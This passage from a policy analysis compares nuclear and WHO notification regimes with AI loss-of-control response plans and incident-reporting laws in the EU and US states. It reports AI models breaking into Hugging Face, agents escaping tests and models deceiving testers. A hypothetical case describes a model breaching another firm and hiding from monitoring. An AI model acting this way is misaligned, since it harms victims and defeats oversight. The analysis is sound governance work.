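The first two answers were enough to require China to notify WHO, even though its officials had not established what the disease was or whether people could catch it from each other. A rule that required proof of either would have delayed the warning by weeks, because Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people.

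The regulations also set deadlines. A state should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours, and it must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment through its National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. Because the 24 hours begin only once the assessment is finished, a government that would prefer not to report can delay by prolonging the assessment. The 2005 regulations therefore let WHO act on news reports and other unofficial sources. WHO can ask a government to verify a rumour, and the government has 24 hours to reply.

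WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of outside experts. The affected state can give its views but cannot veto the declaration. A declaration lets WHO recommend measures such as screening travellers and puts pressure on governments to act, though they are free to ignore the recommendations.

### How the health rules worked in practice

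WHO learned of the Wuhan cluster from the city's public announcement and from an online disease-alert service, before any formal notification through the focal point. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but researchers elsewhere, who needed the sequence to develop tests and vaccines, did not see it until 11 January.

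WHO was also slow. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come a week earlier. The panel was more critical of the many governments that then spent February waiting to see how bad the outbreak would get. The regulations provided no way to force them to act on WHO's warning.

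In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the omicron variant of the virus, and the country promptly reported it. Within days, other governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for being good at detecting variants. The trade penalties that the Venice signatories proposed could discourage reporting in the same way.

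In 2024, governments amended the International Health Regulations to create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and to require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations at home. A new committee of states is supposed to help members comply, but it cannot punish them, and the affected government still makes the first assessment. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them that July and left WHO in January 2026. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, warns that without American leadership and money, WHO may be poorly placed to watch for outbreaks or to make governments share data.

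| Question | Nuclear conventions | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The state responsible for the facility; the IAEA | The state where the outbreak occurs; WHO |
| What triggers action? | An actual or likely release that could affect safety in another country | One case of four listed diseases, or two "yes" answers in Annex 2 |
| Who is told, and how fast? | States that may be affected and the IAEA, at once | WHO, within 24 hours of the assessment |
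| What information is shared? | Time, place, cause, size of the release, weather, protective measures | Laboratory results, source of the risk, cases and deaths, measures taken |
| What may responders do? | Foreign teams may help if the state asks, under its direction | WHO may declare an emergency and recommend measures |
| Has the arrangement been exercised or used? | Yes, in about ten exercises a year and at Fukushima | Yes, in several declared emergencies, including COVID-19 |
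| What follows if someone does not comply? | Talks, then arbitration or a court unless a state has opted out; no penalty | Talks, and arbitration if both sides accept it; no penalty |

The nuclear and disease agreements cover every row of the table, while the Venice text does not. Both are weakest in the last row, yet most states do report most of the time, probably in part because they expect others to find out anyway.

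### Whether outsiders could detect an AI incident

Radiation and viruses cross borders, and people on the other side can detect them. Radiation alarms in Sweden exposed the Chernobyl accident. On 13 January 2020, Thailand confirmed a case of the new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, which showed that the outbreak was no longer local. A government that expects discovery has a reason to report first and keep some control over how the event is presented. The notification convention also provides for countries that cannot rely on a neighbour to report an accident. A country without nuclear activities that borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system.

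The most serious flaw in the analogy is that many AI incidents would leave nothing for a foreign monitor to measure. Thieves who copy a model's weights leave the original file in place, and if a model deceives its testers, the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which a developer can see that someone has taken its model's weights, but not the harm that follows outside its systems. A government cannot notify others about an event that its companies have kept from it, so a treaty copied from the nuclear one would achieve little in a country without domestic reporting laws.

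The flaw does not affect every incident, because some have victims outside the company. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own evidence and made the attack public. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has written that he sometimes wonders what would have happened if it had not, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Like the Swedish alarms in 1986, Hugging Face's disclosure revealed an incident from the outside, but it depended on a company's willingness to admit to a break-in.

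Another difficulty, raised by Mengesha, is that AI harms often do not fall into categories as clear as those for nuclear accidents and diseases. A model might copy itself out of a laboratory and then do nothing, and nobody would know how dangerous the situation was. Psychological harm to users might build up slowly, with no single event to report. Slow harms are a problem for any system that relies on notification. The escaped model is less of a problem, because the Annex 2 questions were written for events that nobody yet understands. Officials using an AI version could be asked whether the event is serious, unexpected and able to spread abroad, and they could answer "yes" to two of those questions without knowing what the model was going to do.

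The deadlines are harder to transfer to AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* proposes reporting critical AI incidents within about 72 hours, which it describes as in line with practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. For warnings between states, however, the nuclear convention requires immediate notification and the health regulations allow 24 hours after assessment. The commentary also says that these industries adopted such standards without waiting for treaties. That may be true of rules within an industry, but the duty to warn other countries about a reactor accident came from a treaty. Seventy-two hours would suit a thorough written report, but a model spreading between data centres could be far out of reach by then. The nuclear approach of sending a short message at once and details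 later therefore seems a better fit.

Both systems also improved mainly after disasters. The nuclear conventions followed Chernobyl, and governments rewrote the health regulations after SARS and amended them after COVID-19. Mengesha argues that AI governance should not learn this way, since the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter. He thinks openness about plans might help a good deal, even without a binding commitment. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file their plans for a set of scenarios. A cloud provider might state what evidence would make it cut off a customer, what it would do next and which staff it had set aside for the task. The registry's staff could then compare the plans and find gaps before an emergency happened. Because companies could file promises they didn't intend to keep, Mengesha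 suggests making them post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Requiring a bond would need a law and would make the registry much less voluntary.

### A pathogen or a missile?

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Yang (2026) applied the health analogy to relations between the two countries in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. The United States had proposed a channel for telling each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Yang objects that such channels are usually modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, stay in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, but he argues that this is not true of most AI risk. He would have preferred a real early-warning system.

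Yang's evidence is how quickly models spread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. A fault in a popular model could therefore appear in dozens of countries at once, and a call between two governments would not reach most of the people affected. The figures come from one marketplace and measure how widely people use the models, not how dangerous they are, but they support his point that AI systems spread beyond the countries where they were built.

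Another advantage of the analogy is that a government can report an outbreak without admitting to aggression, because outbreaks are usually nobody's deliberate act. Under rules like those for disease, a country that reported an AI accident would be asking for help with a hazard, as a country with a new strain of influenza does.

Governments don't mistake influenza outbreaks for military attacks, but an AI system that breaks into another country's power grid can look like a hostile government's hackers. The country under attack may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. It needs a credible assurance from the other government that the intrusion was an accident, which a surveillance network run by scientists cannot give. Officials are more likely to believe such an assurance from counterparts they already know, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of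 talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before a crisis.

A channel between two governments is also much easier to create. WHO's system depends on nearly two hundred states, offices in each of them and money that members can withdraw. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models, so the American and Chinese governments could cover many of the worst early incidents. They would also find it easier to agree on what to keep secret. China was slow to release the genetic sequence of a virus even though the sequence had no commercial value, and neither country is likely to share details of its best AI models more readily.

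Yang's model fits AI systems that anyone can download and that already run worldwide. The hotline fits an unreleased AI model that escapes from a laboratory. In that case, one government may be able to find out quickly what happened, and the other urgently needs to know. But the official who answers can pass on only what the company has reported, and in July 2026 OpenAI did not know at first that the attackers were its own models.

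## RAND's plan for responding to loss of control

A year before the Hugging Face intrusion, Somani and six colleagues studied how developers and governments would find out about such an event and what they could do about it. RAND published their 61-page report on 30 July 2025, after its standard peer review. The researchers assessed existing measures, including tests of new models, companies' published safety policies and ordinary security software.

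RAND defines loss of control as a failure to constrain a general-purpose AI system that acts on its own, where the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. A program that can only trade shares would therefore not count, however much money it lost. An AI agent that a criminal released on purpose and that did what the criminal wanted presumably wouldn't count either. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, officials don't have to wait for a catastrophe. But they do have to guess how bad an unfinished event could become, and two governments could easily guess differently.

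The report divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. It is more specific than the Venice statement about who should do what.

| Stage | What was missing in 2025 | Work for developers | Work for governments | Work for AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A common way to analyse the risk; agreement on which abilities and warning signs matter | Better standard tests, developed with researchers | A shared definition and criteria, agreed with developers; tracking of computing resources | None named |
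| Escalation | A consistent approach across companies; a threshold for starting an emergency response | Escalation procedures and regular exercises | Possibly mandatory reporting; disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers | Coordination across sectors and borders, with developers and ministries |
| Containment | Adequate technical methods | Fast and flexible containment measures; research into new ones | Better security for model weights and algorithms | Safety research, including validated safety cases, with developers and outside researchers |

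### Detection

In 2025, early warning depended mostly on developers, who tested their models before release and monitored them afterwards. Independent evaluators checked only a limited part of this work. Somani and colleagues want standard tests that are reliable and valid. A reliable test gives the same result when repeated, and a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that behaves well only during testing could produce consistent results that don't reflect how it behaves in use.

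Tracking computing resources, as recommended, would help governments respond if a model escapes. Advanced models need powerful computers, so officials who already know where the large data centres are and who runs them would know whom to call.

### The missing threshold

The report's central finding is that there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Once somebody has noticed a problem, they have to decide how serious it is, and companies' safety policies had no consistent approach to that decision.

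Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" did set thresholds, but these depend on what a model can do. Suppose an engineer finds that a model under test has been using computers outside the test. She could use her company's levels to check which safeguards the model should have had, but not to decide whether to alert the chief executive or call a ministry. If each company has to settle this for itself, a government may get many alarms from one developer and none from another, without being able to conclude that the second is safer.

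*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is an attempt to fill the gap. It proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, isolated incidents have occurred in systems that people are using. At level 3, several incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically concealing what it does. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

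These levels give officials shared terms, but they are easier to apply to a trend than to a single fast event. The Hugging Face intrusion was one incident, which suggests level 2, but it did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. A level triggers a response only if a government attaches a duty to it, such as telephoning a particular office within an hour.

Somani and colleagues assign the escalation procedures to developers and ask governments only to "consider" mandatory reporting. Later RAND exercises suggest that this was too cautious. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the 2025 report, describes sessions in which participants talked through an invented crisis. Governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share, which is the same weakness as in the 2025 plan,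 and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. These findings depend on how realistic the script was.

### Why ordinary security may not be enough

Firewalls, malware detection and software that monitors individual computers mostly look for intruders or for programs that behave like known threats. An AI agent may be neither, since the company itself installed it, gave it access to files and accounts, and asked it to work quickly without supervision. Telling harmful activity from ordinary work may require understanding what the system is trying to do, and researchers do not yet have dependable ways to find that out. This helps explain why Somani and colleagues think containment requires advances in AI safety research as well as good security.

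Better barriers would still help. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 cases, and in 20 of them the barriers around the agent failed. We can infer little from that figure about how often barriers hold, because failed attempts may never be recorded. More usefully, the developers themselves traced incidents to agents being given tasks they could not complete and having no way to stop. Giving an agent an acceptable way to give up takes much less work than tracking it down afterwards.

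### Whether anyone can plan containment in advance

RAND recommends that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment, which assumes that they can prepare for a system whose behaviour they failed to predict. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that much of this preparation is possible, because even a highly capable AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity. Planners can work out how to cut these off without knowing what the system will do.

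His plan depends on the cause. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, with none of them trying to escape. For these cases he proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers can reset quickly. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them, and he thinks companies and governments could install versions for AI now at fairly low political cost. If a system actively resists control, he would have officials escalate in steps, with more senior approval for each:

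- isolating the system, with disruption to no more than one data centre;
- shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network;
- shutting down critical infrastructure, including electricity.

Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. This is a useful addition because RAND's three stages end at containment.

Gruetzemacher accepts that the last step could harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and he would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose control of its future. Vermeer, who assessed last-resort options for RAND in 2025, found serious limits and risks in every one. Shutting down the internet, for example, would be very difficult technically and logistically. Leaders might also refuse to carry out a plan that harmed so many of their own citizens. Gruetzemacher proposes reducing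 the harm beforehand, with more resilient food and medicine supplies and backup power, so that a government could realistically order a shutdown.

The comparison with stock exchanges also has a weakness. American exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, a figure that is public and undisputed. Loss of control has no such measure, so an automatic breaker might trip on harmless activity or miss the real event. Officials would also have to decide early whether they were dealing with an accident or a system that was resisting them.

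American legislators have taken up a simpler version of the idea, a proposal to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that the proposal has support from both parties and some of the industry, but that experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

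Planning seems most realistic where one organisation controls the computers. For example, a developer can already decide who may stop a test at night. Plans for whole networks or countries are much more speculative, because they depend on many owners acting together and on leaders accepting severe damage on uncertain evidence.

### What companies' policies leave out

Mengesha's March 2026 paper is about getting many owners to act together. He says that RAND's report and similar work help with planning a response but do not address how organisations can make credible promises to each other before a crisis. He finds the same omission in companies' safety policies.

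The policies he cites date from 2023 to 2025. He credits them with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But they assume that prevention will work, and he points out that even prevention that is about 99 per cent reliable cannot rule out failure in a system this complex. They do not explain how a company would get from a warning to a decision, so a cloud provider or a regulator cannot know what to expect from it. They also treat each hazard separately, so a company with one policy for hacking and another for biology may have no plan for a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures.

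Mengesha blames incentives more than carelessness. A company that keeps staff on standby or slows a release bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of society. Vague commitments also give managers more freedom and a stronger position when negotiating with regulators.

He draws on experiments about climate change to show why vagueness is dangerous. Players pay into a common fund and suffer a catastrophe if the total falls below a threshold. When they are unsure where the threshold is, contributions collapse because nobody wants to pay if the others may not. This happens even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI companies are not laboratory volunteers, and they can talk to each other for years, but the result is still a further reason to worry about RAND's finding. An unclear threshold might weaken cooperation long before an emergency as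 well as delay the response to one.

Mengesha draws on critical infrastructure protection as well as the nuclear and health agreements. In the United States, a designated federal agency leads each sector, such as energy, and brings its owners and operators together through permanent channels for sharing information. This arrangement is in some ways a closer model for AI than a treaty, because private companies own most of the systems and a government can start domestically.

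### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's main proposal is the registry of response plans. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Each filing would be dated and follow a standard form so reviewers could later compare it with what happened. Most people could have access to the scenarios, but the responses might be visible only to participants and the authority.

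Companies would have incentives beyond the bond they would lose if they failed to act. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or the right to bid for government contracts, while those with poor plans might face more frequent audits. Shamir and colleagues also see public funding and procurement as leverage, in their case for getting information from developers, but this leverage only works on companies that want the money.

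Mengesha lists several ways the registry could fail. The scenarios could be too narrow to include the event that happens, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Participants could mistake a filed plan for readiness, or file promises they lack the staff to keep. Companies might press the panel to ignore awkward threats, and officials might expand the list to enlarge their own powers. He would therefore begin with a small version, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular table-top exercises.

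He thinks a global system is unrealistic for now because rival states distrust each other and have reasons to hide what their models can do. One country, two allies or a group of companies could start, if they use compatible procedures that others can join later. This is practical advice, but it would probably be much easier for Britain and the United States to follow than for the United States and China. A registry without Chinese developers would leave out a large part of the problem.

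### Operating plans or lists of work

| Question | RAND report | Mengesha's registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers, governments, AI safety institutes | Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies; a public authority runs the registry |
| What triggers action? | No threshold yet; governments and developers should agree criteria | The threshold that each organisation files for each scenario |
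| Who is told, and how fast? | Governments, if they make reporting mandatory; no deadline | Participants see plans in advance; no rule for alerts during an incident |
| What information is shared? | Risks, possible incidents, computing resources | Thresholds, planned actions, resources set aside |
| What may responders do? | Use measures that developers have still to prepare | Whatever each has promised; no new legal powers |
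| Has the arrangement been exercised or used? | No; developers should hold regular exercises | No; participants should hold regular exercises |
| What follows if someone does not comply? | No penalty | Loss of a bond or of benefits such as government contracts |

Neither document is an operating plan that officials could follow during an emergency. The RAND report gives a good account of what should already be in place by then. Its recommendations lack dates, costs and an order of work, although some plainly depend on others. For instance, a company cannot properly rehearse an escalation procedure until it has decided what should trigger it. Mengesha offers a way to get other people to write plans, which is more useful than another list because reviewers could at least test a filed plan.

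### The case for settling definitions first

The RAND report sensibly makes agreeing on a shared definition and criteria the first detection task. The best-known definitions, in the *International AI Safety Report* and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, differ on which outcomes count and how soon they might occur. A law that lets a minister order a shutdown during a "loss of control" needs a definition that a court can apply. Mengesha also warns that false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed detections let harm build up.

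Without common terms, researchers can group safe outcomes with unsafe ones. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, an agent's attempt at a task can end in completion, a safe stop or an escape. Yet a third of the evaluations reviewed put safe stops in the same category as cases where the agent went beyond its task or broke its instructions. A regulator who used those results to set a threshold could punish a company whose agents stop when they should.

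Mengesha nevertheless argues that organisations cannot wait to coordinate until they agree on the threats. Organisations that disagree about how likely an event is can still tell each other what they would do if it happened. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that a response should work even when detection is poor.

Replacing the single definition with degrees of severity may help. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarizes a report that separates "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control so that governments can start preparing now. Apollo, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed definitions from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as well as from AI. Using these degrees, a state could require a telephone call for a mild case and compulsory shutdown only for a severe one.

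The argument for agreeing on definitions first is strongest for compulsory measures, since nobody should be fined or lose a data centre over an undefined term. It is weak for much of the other work. Without an agreed definition, a ministry can still publish a 24-hour telephone number and a cloud provider can still practise suspending an account.

### What has happened since

Some of what RAND recommended now exists, though not necessarily because of the report. In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires large developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. Researchers have also held more exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios, while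 Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that the industry's planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who would write the laws that followed. That is different from rehearsing a shutdown, although OpenAI's exercises may include both.

Other items remain unfinished. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of scientific priorities published in July, still lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk and incident response as needing research. Mengesha's registry appears to remain a proposal. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after agents broke out of tests that summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace. Stronger containment is useful, but a developer that cannot tell when a model has escaped will still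 be late in warning others.

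## Incident-reporting laws in the European Union and US states

A developer that detects an escape may be legally required to report it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require companies to tell officials about serious AI incidents within days or, in urgent cases, hours. These laws are much more precise than the Venice statement's call for "incident reporting". But most of their reporting requirements apply only after harm has happened, and none of the laws requires officials to warn a government outside the EU.

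### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes two reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" AI systems, which do sensitive work such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the models that American laws call frontier models. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the Act to companies based outside the EU if they place their products on the EU market, so an American or Chinese developer may have to report to European officials.

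Both duties use the term "serious incident". Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance on reporting, defines it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an online edition of the provision, lists them:

- a death, or "serious harm to a person's health";
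- "serious and irreversible disruption" to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules "intended to protect fundamental rights", such as privacy;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a medical AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the patient's injury counts. But the harm must have occurred, so a near miss does not qualify. "Irreversible" also sets a high bar for infrastructure, since read literally it could exclude a blackout that engineers end after two days. The academic commentary *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned that the threshold for a serious incident would be hard to assess uniformly.

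Article 73 sets the deadlines for high-risk systems. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) reports to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There are also outer limits, which run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident:

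- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for anything else.

The company may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, much as states do under the nuclear notification convention. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, but it does not need their permission. This rule should therefore protect evidence without delaying an urgent repair for long.

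These deadlines have little practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules from their original date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, companies will probably have little to report under it before the end of 2027.

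The Commission was also late with its guidance on Article 73. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. One aim of the draft, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), was consistency with international efforts such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The draft does not cover reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk, the models most likely to be involved in a loss of control.

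Developers of those models already have a duty to report under Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires them to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The Commission could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026, according to its guidance for companies.

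The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay." The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance in another way. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

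The five-day category matters for loss of control because a model can break into another company's computers without injuring anyone. Under the Code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission's reporting template repeats this, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason for companies to stay silent, though they may still fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

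### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify as frontier developers under SB 53, because the law does not require companies to publish how much computing power they used. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that on 26 January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large one. The number has probably grown since.

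Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, without authorisation, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

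A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

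A company could read the clause on catastrophic risk as covering only catastrophic harm, or as also covering smaller harm from the kind of danger the definition describes. A cautious company would report the smaller harm anyway, but others could use the narrower reading to justify not reporting it. The law does not define "loss of control."

Gomez and colleagues point out that only the deception clause can apply without confirmed harm. They cite a slightly wider definition from the law's whistleblower protections, under which a theft of model weights also counts if it damages property. The duty to report covers such a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

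The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so a company could warn local police on the first day, and the office that reviews AI incidents might not hear until later.

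The reporting form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model, so a report is easy to file quickly. The developer may add to its report later but does not have to, whereas the EU requires a complete report to follow an incomplete one. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries might reveal some problems inside a company, though too late to help in an emergency.

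### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortened the reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

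The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief test is an important improvement on California's wording, which gives a company 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The test makes it harder for a company to argue that it has not yet discovered one, much as a government might prolong its assessment of an outbreak. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and is not an emergency agency.

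Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that many of its duties begin in 2028. The reporting section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no later date, so it appears to apply from January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it occurred. New York and Illinois both keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

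| Rules | In effect | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Set by each member state |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
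| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
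| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU for breaching Article 55, but at most $1 million in California for failing to report an incident. The state fines apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller companies that have trained a frontier model have the same duty to report. Under the penalty section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the attorney general can sue for a failure to report, as in the other two states.

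Federal law could replace some of these duties. Each of the three states has a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois would also expect the federal rule to require independent audits. New York would still require a copy of any report a company sent to federal officials, but California would not. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could matter for military work.

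### One incident under each law

Suppose that at nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027, a large American developer finds that a model it sells in Europe has broken into a German freight company's computers and copied some business files. The developer had told the model to work only on the developer's own network. Nobody is hurt, the lorries are still running, and the freight company expects to spend about a million euros on repairs.

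Article 73 does not apply, because the model is not a high-risk system. Article 55 covers the model, but the company would have to decide whether a serious incident has occurred. It is unclear whether a million euros counts as "serious harm to property". If the copied files include personal data, the intrusion may also breach rules that protect fundamental rights. A company that has signed the Code has a clearer answer, because the Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that has not signed could argue that none of the four kinds of harm has occurred. If the model were unreleased, the company could also argue that the Act did not yet cover it, since the Act applies to models that companies place on the market.

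In California, New York and Illinois, the company can immediately rule out most of the triggers because nobody has died or been injured and the damage is far below a billion dollars. Only the deception clause could still require a report, and it does not apply if the model did not try to hide what it was doing.

Suppose the engineers also find that the model disguised its activity from the company's monitoring software. The exception for deception tests does not apply, because this happened in ordinary use. The company would still have to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides so, it must report the behaviour, and the deadline varies by jurisdiction.

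| Rules | If the model hid nothing | If it deceived the developer and showed increased catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No report | No report |
| EU Code of Practice | Saturday 6 March, if the breach is serious | Saturday 6 March, if the breach is serious |
| New York and Illinois | No report | Thursday 4 March |
| California | No report | Tuesday 16 March |

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois apply only if the event meets the definition, so in this example the wording of the trigger matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. The company also makes the first judgement about its own model, when it has good reasons to prefer a reassuring answer.

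The freight company could also try to report the intrusion itself, since all three states must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face's disclosure in July 2026 showed how useful a victim's evidence can be. But officials only have to review reports from developers, and "may" review the others. A victim might also not know which company's model had attacked it.

### What officials may do with a report

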